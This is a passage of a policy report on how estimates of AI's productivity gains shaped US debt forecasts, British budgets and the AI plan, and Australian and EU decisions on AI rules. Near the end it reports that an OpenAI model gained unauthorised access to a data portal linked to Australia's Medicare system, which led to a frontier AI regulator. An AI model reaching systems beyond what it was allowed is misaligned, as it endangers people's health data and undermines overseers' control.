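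AI's effect on the federal debt depends partly on who earns the extra income, because the government taxes wages more heavily than returns on capital. In Dynan and colleagues' most extreme scenario, AI adds a full percentage point to annual TFP growth, the unemployment rate is 2 points higher, and the share of adults in the labour force is 4 points lower. All the extra income goes to owners of capital in the richest fifth of households. Dynan and colleagues assume the government would collect about 15 per cent of that income in tax, compared with 25.9 per cent if the same households earned it in a normal mixture of wages and profits. Debt after thirty years is 49 points of GDP lower in this scenario. With the normal mixture it would be 94 points lower, which would leave the debt smaller relative to GDP than it is today. The tax treatment of AI's gains therefore matters about as much as whether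 growth rises by half a point or a full point.

An extra percentage point of growth that goes to capital improves the debt outlook no more than half a point that goes to the richest fifth as a mix of wages and capital income. Forecasting AI's effect on the budget therefore requires estimating who receives the added income and in what form, as well as how much growth AI adds.

Job losses would also bring demands for spending, which Dynan and colleagues leave out of these totals. Economists at Yale's Budget Lab modelled productivity growth of 2.5 per cent a year and found that debt would level off as a share of the economy if there were no mass unemployment. If many people lost their jobs and the government supported them, the budget would still improve, but by less (Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook*, 2026). Martha Gimbel, who runs the Budget Lab, told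 Fortune (2026) that AI was unlikely to be "some kind of free, infinite money tree". Filiz Unsal, a deputy director at the OECD, said that an AI surge could lower other rich countries' debt in 2036 by 10 percentage points, from about 150 per cent of GDP, provided it increased employment (Hargreaves Lansdown's *AI boom will be no free pass for debt-laden major economies*).

Brookings' *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?* (Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash, 2026), the most optimistic of the careful studies, estimates that a large productivity shock would cut the deficit by about 5 per cent of GDP by 2036, but that more than half of this gain could be lost. Bove (2026), in *AI could wipe $2.2 trillion off the national debt*, lists longer lifespans, a shrinking labour force and an AI arms race among the reasons. Bove's headline is misleading. Five per cent of GDP in 2036 is about $2.3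 trillion, so the $2.2 trillion is probably the reduction in a single year's deficit, not in the total debt.

### Did the low figure restrain the 2025 act?

Trump's One Big Beautiful Bill, the tax and spending law he signed on 4 July 2025, is the largest recent test of whether official forecasts restrain Congress. Congress passed it through reconciliation, which lets the Senate approve budget laws by a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. The act extended the 2017 tax cuts and cut spending on social programmes such as Medicaid, the health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The CBO estimates that it will add $4.7 trillion to deficits over 2026–2035, including its effects on the economy and the interest on the extra debt.

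Lawmakers had been warned, and they had an estimate of the act's effect on growth. In June 2025 the CBO published a second estimate of the House version that included economic feedback. The CBO found that tax incentives for research, oil and gas leasing on federal land and sales of radio spectrum would raise total factor productivity (TFP). It also found that restrictions on immigration would lower TFP by reducing the number of scientists and engineers, and that changes to student grants and loans would shift the workforce towards less productive jobs.

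The CBO first put a specific allowance for AI in its baseline seven months after the act became law, so no such figure could have restrained anyone when it passed. If the February 2026 assumption had been available, it would have been worth about $300 billion, or 6 per cent of the act's cost. The BIS median of 0.5 points would have been worth about $1.5 trillion. To cover the whole $4.7 trillion, AI would have had to add almost 1.6 points a year from the start, slightly more than Goldman's estimate and about sixteen times the CBO's.

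A different AI forecast probably would not have changed the outcome, even though the Senate was so evenly divided that the vice president had to break the tie. The act's supporters already disputed the CBO's method, and Senate Republicans measured the extension of the 2017 tax cuts against a baseline in which those cuts never expired, which made extending them appear to cost nothing. Lawmakers willing to change the baseline by trillions of dollars would not have been deterred by a disagreement over a tenth of a point. A much higher AI figure would have given them a better argument for an act they were going to pass anyway, and a lower one would have given their opponents almost no new arguments.

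Both sides have since found support in the data. In August 2026 the CBO raised its estimate of the year's non-tariff revenue by $50 billion. The House Budget Committee's *New CBO Report Highlights Revenue Gains from One Big Beautiful Bill* (2026) quotes the committee's Republican chairman, Jodey Arrington, crediting the act. Inflation, high share prices and the AI investment boom also raise tax receipts, and the revision does not separate their effects from the act's. Even if the act had produced the whole increase, $50 billion is about a tenth of its average annual cost.

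The CBO's AI assumption may have more influence on the next Congress than it had on the last. If the agency raised it from 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points in early 2027, projected deficits would fall by about $1.2 trillion without any vote in Congress, not counting the effect of any rise in interest rates. Lawmakers could treat the lower projections as a reason to worry less about the debt, or as room for new tax cuts and spending. New tax cuts and spending would cancel the improvement. The CBO's scoring would not show that Congress had spent a gain AI had yet to produce, because a conventional estimate counts only a bill's own cost.

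## The United Kingdom: the budget forecast and the AI growth plan

British ministers accept their official forecaster's figures and set taxes based on them, whereas the White House openly disagrees with the official US forecaster about how fast the economy will grow. In the British figures, AI adds 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth by 2030. But when ministers launched a national AI plan in January 2025, they quoted an estimate of up to 1.5 points, more than seven times as large.

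### How a tenth of a point becomes billions of pounds

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) has produced the UK's official economic and budget forecasts since 2010. Ministers decide taxes and spending, but the OBR's three-member independent committee decides the forecast's assumptions. The law requires the committee to judge whether the government is on course to meet its main budget rule. Under that rule, revenue in 2029-30 must at least cover day-to-day spending, which excludes investment. The government's fiscal headroom is the amount by which it is forecast to meet that rule.

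The OBR has to supply a single number, because a range could show the government both meeting and missing its rule. In the foreword to its October *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), the OBR's committee says the law requires it to produce "a precise forecast for a set of very uncertain outcomes". Headroom is also a small difference between two very large totals. Revenue and spending each exceed £1.5 trillion a year by the end of the forecast, while the headroom in March 2025 was £10 billion.

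The OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (November 2025) gives a rule of thumb that if nominal GDP grew 0.1 percentage points a year more slowly, the balance in 2029-30 would worsen by £8 billion. Simple arithmetic accounts for most of that figure. After four years the economy would be about 0.4 per cent smaller, which is £14 billion on a GDP of £3.5 trillion. The government collects about 42 per cent of GDP in revenue, so it would lose £6 billion. The rest probably comes from interest on the extra borrowing and from the freeze on income tax thresholds, which means slower pay growth reduces revenue by more than the average tax rate implies. Spending would hardly fall, because ministers set departments' budgets in pounds and not as a share of GDP.

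By the same rule, a cut of 0.3 points would cost £24 billion. The OBR estimated that the cut it made would reduce revenue by £16 billion, so the rule of thumb can overstate the cost by up to half. Both sums were larger than the headroom.

### The cut of November 2025

On 26 November 2025, the day of the Budget, the OBR lowered its forecast of medium-term growth in output per hour from 1.3 to 1.0 per cent a year. The whole reduction was in TFP growth, from 1.1 to 0.8 per cent. The OBR left the contribution of investment unchanged at 0.2 points.

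In *Alternative scenarios for trend productivity* (March 2025), the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) acknowledged that its successive forecasts had been too optimistic and that over a decade it had lowered its assumption for trend productivity growth from about 2.2 to 1.25 per cent. Output per hour grew by 2.1 per cent a year between 1998 and 2007, by 0.6 per cent between 2010 and 2019, and by 0.4 per cent between 2020 and 2024. The OBR had expected growth in total factor productivity to recover to halfway between its rates before and after the 2008 financial crisis, but by autumn 2025 it had not done so, even though the shocks of the pandemic and the 2022 energy crisis were receding.

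The OBR concluded that more of the weakness was permanent. Trade had stopped growing as a share of the economy, and the OBR expected new tariffs and Brexit to reduce it. Finance, manufacturing and information technology no longer contributed as much to growth as they had before 2008. An ageing population was also drawing more workers into health and social care, where output per hour is relatively low.

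AI was one of the few items that pushed the forecast up. The OBR set out its reasoning in *Forecasting productivity* (2025), a briefing paper published the same day. According to Bloomberg's *AI May Help Britain's Economy, But Not Soon Enough for Labour* (2025), the OBR thought AI could raise productivity growth by as much as 0.8 percentage points within ten years, with most of the effect in the second half of that period. The central forecast includes only 0.2 points, and not until 2030.

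The range depends mainly on adoption. The OBR expects AI's effect to build up as more firms use it, and judges that over the next five years it will be smaller than the boost from computers and the internet before 2008. AI's contribution to growth in any year is roughly the share of the economy that newly adopts it multiplied by the new users' productivity gain. The share of British businesses using some form of AI rose from 15 to 30 per cent in the two years to September 2026, or 7.5 points a year. At that pace, new users would have to become about 2.7 per cent more productive for AI to add 0.2 points to annual growth, and almost 11 per cent more productive for it to add 0.8. This illustration is not the OBR's own calculation, and it treats all firms as the same size. But it shows why the OBR expects the larger effect later, since firms usually need years to reorganise their work around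 a new technology.

The AI allowance makes up a quarter of the 0.8 per cent TFP growth that the OBR expects in 2030. AI accounts for up to two-fifths of the increase from 0.3 per cent in 2026, and the OBR attributes the rest to the fading of past shocks and to planning reforms. Without AI, the forecast for productivity growth would have been about 0.8 per cent instead of 1.0.

The OBR's figure of 0.2 points looks cautious as a forecast for 2030. The Bank of England puts AI's recent contribution at 0.1 to 0.2 points a year, so the OBR is assuming that AI will add no more in 2030 than it may be adding now. The OECD's range for the UK starts at 0.4. However, the OBR's figure matches the one for Europe from staff at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and is a little below Haskel and Corrado's 0.3. It was also easier to defend when the OBR chose it, a year before the Bank published its estimate.

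### The argument over the cut

Before the Budget, two British think tanks disagreed over whether to downgrade the productivity forecast. In *Trend setters*, the Resolution Foundation, which studies living standards, supported a downgrade. It argued that the cut was overdue, because it reflected long-running trends, and would cost the Treasury less than most people assumed. On the measure the foundation used, productivity had grown by only 0.1 per cent a year since the pandemic. The foundation argued that a forecaster who has repeatedly overestimated growth should stop waiting for a rebound.

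The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR) thought it was the wrong time for the OBR to cut its forecast. *Navigating in the fog* pointed out that the latest official data were exactly on the path the OBR had forecast in March. Statisticians often revise those data heavily, so a cut based on them might soon look mistaken. Critics had cited the Bank of England's lower forecast as a reason for the OBR to cut, but the Bank had just raised it. Once IPPR adjusted for hours worked, the Bank's forecast was only about 0.1 points below the OBR's. IPPR estimated that a downgrade could cost between nothing and £44 billion.

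Some economists also cited AI when arguing against a cut. City AM's *OBR risks being ‘unreasonably pessimistic’ as Reeves set to be given leeway* reported an analysis that opposed any cut of more than 0.1 points, partly because AI might be a general-purpose technology like electricity. This argument is weaker than IPPR's, because if AI will raise growth mostly in the 2030s, it is a poor reason to expect more revenue in 2029-30.

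IPPR's warning about revisions proved right within a year. In September 2026 the Office for National Statistics (ONS) published a new method of counting working hours that takes better account of holidays. According to the OBR, this raised the estimate of average growth in output per hour between 2010 and 2024 from 0.4 to 1.0 per cent a year, the same rate the OBR had forecast for the medium term in November 2025. That forecast had seemed to predict an optimistic recovery, but now looks more like a continuation of the average since 2010.

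The revision matters much less for the public finances. If a worker produces £60,000 a year and statisticians cut their estimate of her hours from 1,700 to 1,600, her measured output per hour rises from about £35 to £37.50, but she earns the same and pays the same tax. The revision raised growth in output per worker, which matters more for revenue, only from 0.6 to 0.7 per cent a year. If the OBR raises its productivity forecast because of the new data, it will probably have to lower its forecast of average hours as well. The Resolution Foundation's case therefore still holds for tax, even though the figures for output per hour that seemed to support it have changed.

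### What the chancellor did

Rachel Reeves, then chancellor (finance minister), raised taxes by £26 billion a year by 2029-30. The productivity cut explains little of that sum, though many people had expected it to force her to raise taxes. The OBR had also raised its forecasts of wages and inflation, and higher wages and prices bring in more tax. Wages matter particularly because the government takes about 40 per cent of labour income and only 17 per cent of company profits. Forecast revenue in 2029-30 was therefore £16 billion higher than the OBR had forecast in March, despite the productivity cut. Forecast spending rose by £22 billion, and headroom fell from £10 billion to £4 billion.

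The Budget then added £11 billion of spending, mostly to reverse earlier welfare cuts and to end a limit on benefits for families with more than two children. The largest tax measure, an extended freeze on income tax thresholds, raises £8 billion. Including its indirect effects on the economy, the package raised headroom by £18 billion, to £22 billion. Reeves was thus mainly funding new spending and a larger safety margin. The OBR put the chance of meeting the rule at 59 per cent, up from 54 per cent in March.

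Even so, the growth assumption could have changed the size of the tax rises. The OBR published two alternative productivity scenarios, and subtracting the £18 billion shows what Reeves would have faced in each without the Budget.

| Medium-term productivity growth | Balance in 2029-30 after the Budget | Balance without the Budget measures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (growth stays weak) | £6 billion deficit | £24 billion deficit |
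| 1.0% (central forecast) | £22 billion surplus | £4 billion surplus |
| 1.5% (past shocks fade faster and AI does more) | £59 billion surplus | £41 billion surplus |

In the high scenario, Reeves could have met her rule without raising taxes and still had a larger margin than the £29 billion previous chancellors kept on average. In the low scenario, she would have broken the rule even after raising taxes by £26 billion.

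Only part of the gap between these scenarios comes from AI, but that part alone was large enough to matter for the Budget. If AI's contribution rises in equal steps from nothing in 2025 to 0.2 points in 2030, it makes the economy about 0.4 per cent larger by 2029. That is worth £8 billion by the OBR's rule of thumb, or about £5 billion if the rule overstates the effect as much as it did for the productivity cut. Both figures exceed the £4 billion of headroom left before the Budget. With no allowance for AI, the forecast would have shown Reeves missing her rule before she announced anything, and she would have needed another £5 billion to £8 billion to reach the same margin. With an allowance rising to 0.4 points, the OECD's lowest figure for the UK, she could have dropped most of the threshold freeze and kept the same margin. This is one of the few budget and interest-rate decisions of 2025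 and 2026 in which the choice of AI estimate plausibly affected what people paid in tax.

The OBR said its decision did not reflect any particular government policy, according to the BBC's *UK growth forecasts lowered from next year* (2025). Reeves promised to beat the forecasts, as the economy had that year. Her confidence did not give her more money to spend, because the rule applies to the OBR's forecast.

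### The forecasts of 2026

The AI figure has not changed after two more forecasts and a change of chancellor. In March 2026 the OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026) kept both its TFP forecast and its forecast of 1 per cent medium-term productivity growth. It left out the usual assessment of the budget rules because the government had decided that the OBR should make one only once a year, at the Budget, although it still publishes two forecasts a year. A small revision in spring is now less likely to force a chancellor to change taxes at short notice. But a revision to AI's expected effect could go six months without an official statement of how it changes headroom.

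Jonathan Haskel, whose research with Corrado produced one of the higher American estimates, now chairs the OBR. The October forecast, the first he signed, still has AI adding 0.2 points a year by the medium term. The OBR did not go higher because the recent improvement in productivity is too general to attribute easily to AI and covers only a year and a half. Output per worker in information and communication grew at an annual rate of 7.6 per cent between late 2024 and mid-2026, faster than the 5.6 per cent of the years before the pandemic. Growth also sped up in professional and scientific services, but it did so too in hotels and restaurants, to 3.2 per cent, and in shops, to 2.4 per cent, where AI has probably changed less. In finance, a heavy user of information technology, output per worker almost stopped growing.

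John Healey delivered the Budget on 28 October. The outlook had worsened because of the war in the Middle East and higher interest rates, not productivity (Alencar, 2026, *Healey faces ‘£11bn hole’ as growth slashed and inflation to rise*). Before any new measures, forecast borrowing was £11 billion a year higher on average than in March. Healey let headroom shrink from £22 billion to £15 billion instead of raising taxes broadly. *Budget 2026* (HM Treasury, 2026) defends this by saying that a buffer is there "to be used when needed". It also says that productivity grew by more than 2 per cent in 2025, but the OBR treats most of such a jump as temporary and puts the underlying rate that year at 0.7 per cent.

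If the allowance for AI is still worth £5 billion to £8 billion in 2029-30, it accounts for between a third and a half of Healey's headroom. Without it he would have had £7 billion to £10 billion, about what Reeves had in March 2025, and would have found it harder to avoid tax rises. Overall productivity growth is a larger risk. If it is 0.5 points higher than forecast, annual borrowing could be £50 billion lower by 2030-31, and if it is 0.5 points lower, borrowing could be £40 billion higher. The OBR gives the government a 56 per cent chance of meeting its rule. Healey would have needed headroom of about £50 billion to raise that to 70 per cent.

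### Where the £47 billion came from

The government used a much larger estimate when it launched its AI plan. The *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), which the science secretary presented to Parliament that January, contains 50 recommendations by the technology entrepreneur Matt Clifford on computing capacity, data, skills and the use of AI in public services. In its press release for the launch, the government quoted an IMF estimate that AI could raise productivity by "as much as 1.5 percentage points a year". It said that these gains, if fully realised, could be worth up to an average of £47 billion a year to the UK over a decade.

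Both figures in that claim are maximums. The 1.5 points applies only if the country fully embraces AI, and the £47 billion only if the gains are fully realised. *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, an official description in the OECD's database of AI policies, adds that the impact "hinges on the wider development and adoption of AI" and could be gradual. The press release gave no lower or central estimate, so readers could not tell how likely the maximums were.

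The government's figure of £47 billion a year appears to be the amount that AI adds each year on top of what it added the year before, because it is almost exactly 1.5 per cent of £3.1 trillion, roughly the average size of the UK economy over the decade. On that reading, the economy would be about £470 billion larger after ten years, and the figure rests on a forecast as high as Goldman's. Most readers would instead take it to mean that the economy would be £47 billion larger on average than otherwise. That would be a modest gain of about 1.6 per cent of GDP, which an extra 0.3 points of annual growth would produce on average over a decade.

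By 2026 ministers had switched to OECD figures. The UK government's *Interim government response to the AI Champions AI adoption plans*, from Liz Kendall's science department, cites the OECD's estimate that AI could raise UK productivity growth by 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points. It says this would add £55 billion to £140 billion to the economy's output by 2030. This range is higher than the earlier £47 billion but reflects a lower estimate, because it is the total gain by 2030, whereas the £47 billion is added each year. Comparing these figures with each other or with the OBR's forecast requires putting them on the same basis.

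| Estimate | Where the government uses it | AI's addition to annual growth | Extra output in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OBR | Taxes and spending | Rising to 0.2 points by 2030 | about £20 billion |
| OECD | Plans for AI adoption, 2026 | 0.4 to 1.3 points | £55 billion to £140 billion |
| IMF | Launch of the Action Plan, 2025 | up to 1.5 points | up to about £235 billion |

The first and last figures in the right-hand column are rough calculations from the growth rates, assuming that the IMF's full effect began in 2025. The bottom of the range that ministers now quote is almost three times the figure used in their budget.

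### Did the figure drive the plan?

At the launch, the government presented the £47 billion estimate alongside its first commitments, including AI Growth Zones, where developers of AI projects such as data centres get planning permission faster (Computer Weekly, *UK government unveils AI-fuelled industrial strategy*). Ministers used the figure to argue for the plan in general. They did not publish a calculation that used this or any other estimate to decide how many zones to create or how much to spend on computing.

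A year later, the UK government said in its *AI Opportunities Action Plan* progress report that it had designated five Growth Zones, opened the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol, committed £2 billion to expanding computing capacity and announced trials of AI tutoring. AI was also helping to read 2.4 million chest X-rays, a third of the NHS total. These are real results, though designating a zone does not mean a data centre is running there. Only the X-ray item describes AI already in use on a large scale, and the government did not report how much staff time AI had saved or how many diagnoses it had improved.

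A different estimate would probably not have changed the plan, since the government kept the same programme when it replaced the IMF's 1.5 points with the OECD's lower range. The spending is small enough to justify on almost any forecast. If AI makes the economy only £20 billion larger in 2030, as the OBR's figure implies, government revenue that year would be about £8 billion higher, four times the £2 billion for computing.

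But that comparison is too generous to the plan, as was the use of the £47 billion. Both count everything AI might do for the economy, most of which would happen without Growth Zones or a supercomputer, because firms can buy AI services from American companies. To decide whether to spend £2 billion, ministers needed an estimate of how much the plan itself would add. The OBR adjusts its forecast for a policy only if the policy changes potential output by at least 0.1 per cent within five years, which is about £3.6 billion a year. A government that expected tens of billions from its plan could have set out a case for meeting that threshold. That case would have been more informative than the IMF's maximum and would have let the public check the results.

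### One government, two figures

The Treasury has kept the larger figure out of its budget. In July 2025 members of Parliament asked whether it had modelled AI's effects on the public finances and whether its long-term modelling included assumptions about AI. Treasury minister Emma Reynolds answered both questions by pointing to the OBR and its productivity assumption (Reynolds, 2025, *Economic Situation*; Reynolds, 2025, *Fiscal Policy*). She noted that faster productivity growth could significantly improve the public finances but did not offer the £47 billion as a forecast.

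It makes sense to treat taxes and investment differently because mistakes in the two cost very different amounts. If the OBR had assumed the IMF's 1.5 points from 2026 and AI had then added only 0.2, the government would have been counting on £75 billion to £110 billion a year by 2029-30 that it would not receive. It would have had to raise taxes or cut spending suddenly, or borrow the money at interest rates that were already high. If it builds more computing capacity than the country needs, it loses at most £2 billion. Investment also takes years to complete, so if a government waits until the productivity data are clear, companies may already have built elsewhere.

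The defence has limits because the OBR's figure is a central estimate, not a cautious one. The committee considers better and worse outcomes about equally likely, and any caution in the budget comes from the headroom the chancellor adds. The IMF figure, by contrast, was an upper limit. A government can quote both honestly, but if it gives taxpayers the central estimate and people who will live near data centres only the upper limit, those residents have a worse basis for judging the decision. They have to weigh the benefits of a Growth Zone against its demands on land, water and electricity, and for them the OBR's £20 billion was at least as relevant as the £47 billion.

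Ministers could have avoided the problem in January 2025 by giving a central estimate alongside the maximum. The OBR had not yet published its 0.2-point estimate, but estimates below the maximum were available, including Acemoglu's, Bergeaud's for the euro area and the OECD's for the United States. The 2026 document improves on this by giving a range, but it does not mention that the budget forecast uses a figure below that range.

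The OBR sets the forecast for the British budget, so neither Reeves nor Healey could write in a higher AI forecast, though both had reasons to want one. The White House built its own budget on 3 per cent growth. The OBR's independence will matter more if AI's contribution starts to rise. At the OBR's maximum of 0.8 points a year, the extra revenue would grow quickly in the 2030s, and a chancellor allowed to count it early could spend it several years before it came in.

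## Australia and the European Union: productivity estimates in decisions on AI rules

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, asked to postpone strict rules the EU had already passed for high-risk AI, meaning systems whose mistakes can do serious harm, for instance in hiring, lending or medicine. On 2 December the Australian government dropped its plan to introduce similar rules.

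Influential economic advisers in both Australia and the European Union had warned that heavy regulation would reduce growth. Their argument depends on three claims: that the gain from AI is large, that the rules would reduce it, and that the loss would exceed the harm the rules prevent. An estimate of AI's effect on productivity supports only the first, so a government that uses one to justify lighter rules still has to show the other two.

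### How Australia arrived at A$116 billion

The Productivity Commission is the Australian government's independent adviser on economic reform. In December 2024 the treasurer, Jim Chalmers, asked it to conduct five inquiries into raising productivity, including one on data and digital technology. According to Information Age's *AI laws should be a last resort*, the commission estimated in an interim report in August 2025 that AI could add A$116 billion to the economy over ten years, and urged the government to pause work on mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI.

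The Productivity Commission's final report, *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), contains the full calculation. It starts from Acemoglu's formula and the lower version of his result, which allows for AI being less useful on difficult tasks.

| Input | Acemoglu | Productivity Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 20% |
| Share of those worth automating | 23% | 70% |
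| Share of the economy affected | 4.6% | 14% |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | 11.5% | 16.4% |
| Gain in TFP over ten years | 0.53% | 2.3% |

Most of the difference comes from the share of tasks judged worth automating. Acemoglu's 23 per cent is based on each firm building its own system at 2022 prices. The Productivity Commission assumed that half of AI use will be custom-built and half will be ready-made products that many firms share. For custom-built systems it used 50 per cent, Aghion and Bunel's forecast of the share that falling costs will make profitable. For ready-made products it used 90 per cent, because the study behind Acemoglu's figure found that 88 per cent of tasks were already worth automating if one system served the whole United States. The average is 70 per cent. The reasoning is persuasive for chatbots, since a subscription costs about A$40 a month and a 1 per cent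 rise in an average worker's productivity is worth about A$150.

The other change concerns capital. Acemoglu assumes that AI saves only labour, so he multiplies a labour saving of 21.5 per cent by labour's share of income, which cuts it by about half. The Productivity Commission argued that a programmer who works faster also needs less office space and equipment for each piece of work. It assumed that AI saves capital as well as labour in half of all uses, and averaged the two cases.

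To turn the 2.3 per cent into dollars, it divided that figure by labour's share of income, 53 per cent, to allow for the extra investment that higher productivity attracts. The result is a 4.3 per cent rise in output per hour, or about A$116 billion on Australia's GDP of A$2.67 trillion.

The A$116 billion is how much higher annual output would be once the whole gain had arrived. Because of the phrase "over the next decade", readers could mistake it for a ten-year total, a misreading like the one over Britain's £47 billion. If the gain built up evenly, the ten-year total would be about A$640 billion.

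The Productivity Commission called its A$116 billion figure a "back of the envelope estimate" and stressed the "considerable uncertainty". It reported that published studies put the gain in total factor productivity anywhere from 0.5 to 13 per cent. It valued the bottom of that range at A$26 billion, and on the same arithmetic the top would be worth about A$650 billion. The Commission said gains above 2.3 per cent were likely, without giving a probability, so it meant the A$116 billion, which corresponds to a 2.3 per cent gain, as a cautious minimum rather than a central forecast.

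It is debatable whether the Productivity Commission's estimate of a 4.3 per cent productivity gain over a decade is cautious. The estimate uses Acemoglu's 20 per cent for exposure, which rests on his doubtful reading of the exposure scores, and Arnon's 40 per cent would double the result. But according to the same report, computers and communications technology added at most 0.3 percentage points a year to Australian growth in the late 1990s, and the internet and mobile phones raised GDP per person by about 3 per cent between 2004 and 2014. A gain of 4.3 per cent in a decade would exceed both, so the estimate is high for a minimum.

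The calculation also assumes that firms will adopt every profitable use within ten years. In early 2025, 82 per cent of Australian firms with 200 to 500 employees had adopted AI, compared with 33 per cent of those with fewer than five. If the share were 50 per cent instead of 70, the gain would fall to about A$83 billion.

The Australian Academy of Technological Sciences and Engineering published a rival estimate, *Unleashing growth*, in November 2025. It put the gain at about A$85 billion without decisive government action, argued that up to A$160 billion more would go unrealised, and called for an extra A$5 billion in government investment. The two bodies used estimates of similar size to support different policies, one for restraint in regulation and the other for public spending.

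### The advice on guardrails

In August 2024 Australia's industry department published ten voluntary guardrails for organisations that develop or use AI, including testing, risk planning and openness about data. A month later it proposed making them compulsory in high-risk settings.

The Productivity Commission thought the guardrails were sensible as voluntary guidance but opposed making them mandatory. It said the proposal ignored existing laws, some of which, such as the rules for medical devices, already require similar steps. The proposal would also have classed every general-purpose model above an unspecified technical threshold as high-risk, which could have included ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, and it regulated firms' procedures rather than the harm they cause. The Commission said agencies should instead look for gaps in their own laws, fill them with technology-neutral rules where possible,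 and use AI-specific rules only as a last resort. Australia's 2024 law on sexual deepfakes is an example of a technology-neutral rule, because it bans sharing such images without consent however someone made them.

These objections do not depend on the size of AI's gain. They would be just as strong if AI were worth A$26 billion.

In their submissions, business groups mostly agreed with the advice. Unions, children's charities and several research centres wanted legislation sooner. Researchers at ADM+S, an Australian centre that studies automated decision-making, argued that AI systems are so complex and opaque that existing laws are extremely hard to apply to them without an overarching act. In its *Submission to the Productivity Commission* (2025), the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney proposed a quick review of existing law alongside work on the guardrails.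 *Making AI safe, responsible and productive for Australia* (2025), an article in the policy journal The Policymaker, warned that delay could expose people to significant harm.

The Productivity Commission replied that guardrails drafted in parallel could not reflect what the reviews found. This is a fair point about drafting, but it does not address the supporters' main concern, which was delay. The final report asked agencies to finish the reviews "as soon as possible" but set no date.

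It also argued that the prospect of regulation deters investment, but its evidence for this is mixed. The Australian Information Industry Association described a "wait-and-see" effect among firms. MYOB, which makes accounting software, mainly wanted to know what the rules would be and when they would apply. Montu, a healthcare company, feared overreach but said that a lack of clear regulation also creates risks. A government can end this uncertainty either by passing a law or by dropping its plans for one.

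### Two changes of course in a year

In its *National AI Plan* (2025), the Australian Government chose to rely on existing laws, with help from a new AI Safety Institute. The legal scholars Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025) called this a "major reversal" on the guardrails in *Australia's national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?* The Productivity Commission delivered its final report eight days after the plan and welcomed the decision. The government also scrapped a planned advisory body of AI experts, according to Bello y Villarino and Fraser (2026) in *Australia's official plan for AI safety*.

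The policy lasted until July 2026, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced mandatory Australian Standards for AI, with a bill to follow in early 2027. Large new data centres will have to put at least as much energy into the grid as they take out, pay for any water infrastructure they need and cover their full share of grid connection costs. Albanese also promised that the law would leave artists in control of whether AI companies may train on their work, although the Productivity Commission had advised watching the copyright question for three years before changing anything. Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* called the announcement a significant change. ADM+S pointed out that the standards were still softer than mandatory guardrails.

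Albanese's speech *AI in Australia's interests* (2026) gives no estimate of AI's effect on GDP. He made a general economic argument against over-regulation, warning that trying to legislate for every risk could mean "missing out on investment altogether". His main themes were sovereignty, secure jobs and fairness to artists.

*Getting it right* (2026), a consultation paper from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, called attracting investment in AI infrastructure an "economic imperative" and described AI training as a step-change in benefits. The Productivity Commission had concluded that most of Australia's gain would come from using AI models, not training them. Even the economic case for the new policy therefore relied little on the A$116 billion estimate, which covers gains from use.

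The larger change came on 10 November 2026, when the government announced a regulator for frontier AI companies, those developing the most advanced models. OpenAI had reported that in June one of its models gained unauthorised access to a data portal linked to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The government commissioned a rapid review in September and accepted all 18 of its recommendations. According to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), frontier AI companies will have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security throughout development and deployment, and notify the government rapidly of incidents. The regulator will be able to impose significant penalties.

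These duties cover fewer companies than the 2024 guardrails would have, because they apply only to frontier developers and not, for example, to a bank that uses AI to assess loans. They are probably tougher on the companies they do cover. They also single out developers of general-purpose models, whose models the Productivity Commission had objected to classing as high-risk.

Its advice is partly consistent with the result, though. It had allowed for AI-specific law where a review found a gap that other rules could not fill, and had warned that AI can make legal responsibility hard to establish. A rapid review after the breach broadly followed that procedure. Supporters of guardrails can reply that the review came after the harm. But it is doubtful that their law would have prevented the breach, because an act passed in 2025 might not have been in full effect by June 2026.

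The A$116 billion estimate stayed the same over these fifteen months, while the policy changed twice. The estimate may have helped persuade the government to drop the guardrails, since ministers were still preparing to regulate AI when the interim report appeared and gave up the plan less than four months later. But they could also defend that decision on other grounds, because the legal objections would have applied even if the estimate had been lower. Ministers still chose to regulate once a model had entered a government system, and ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) describes the new regulator as a response to that breach.

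### Draghi's argument and the European postponement

Mario Draghi, a former president of the ECB and former prime minister of Italy, made the economic case in Europe in a September 2024 report requested by the European Commission. He argued that Europe had fallen behind the United States mainly because it had missed the digital revolution. Outside the technology sector, productivity growth over the previous twenty years had been broadly similar in both. He called for additional investment of €750 billion to €800 billion a year and for simpler regulation. He counted about 100 EU laws focused on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks, and criticised overlaps between the AI Act and the EU's data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

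Draghi based his case mainly on the existing productivity gap, not on a forecast of what AI would add. In September 2025 he went further and proposed pausing the high-risk part of the AI Act until officials better understood its drawbacks. That is a reasonable argument for caution, but it also implies that nobody yet knew how much the rules would cost.

The AI Act, which became law in 2024, applies in stages. Its obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, were due to start on 2 August 2026. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause, and the Commission refused. Four months later it proposed delaying the obligations until technical standards were available, or until December 2027 at the latest.

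The European Parliament and the member governments agreed on fixed dates instead. The obligations for stand-alone systems now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices and machinery, on 2 August 2028. The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. It is meant to reduce the regulatory burden and fix acknowledged problems in carrying out the act, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). From 2 December 2026, it also bans AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent (AKOS, *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*). The National Law Review warns companies against treating the law as a broad pause in regulation.

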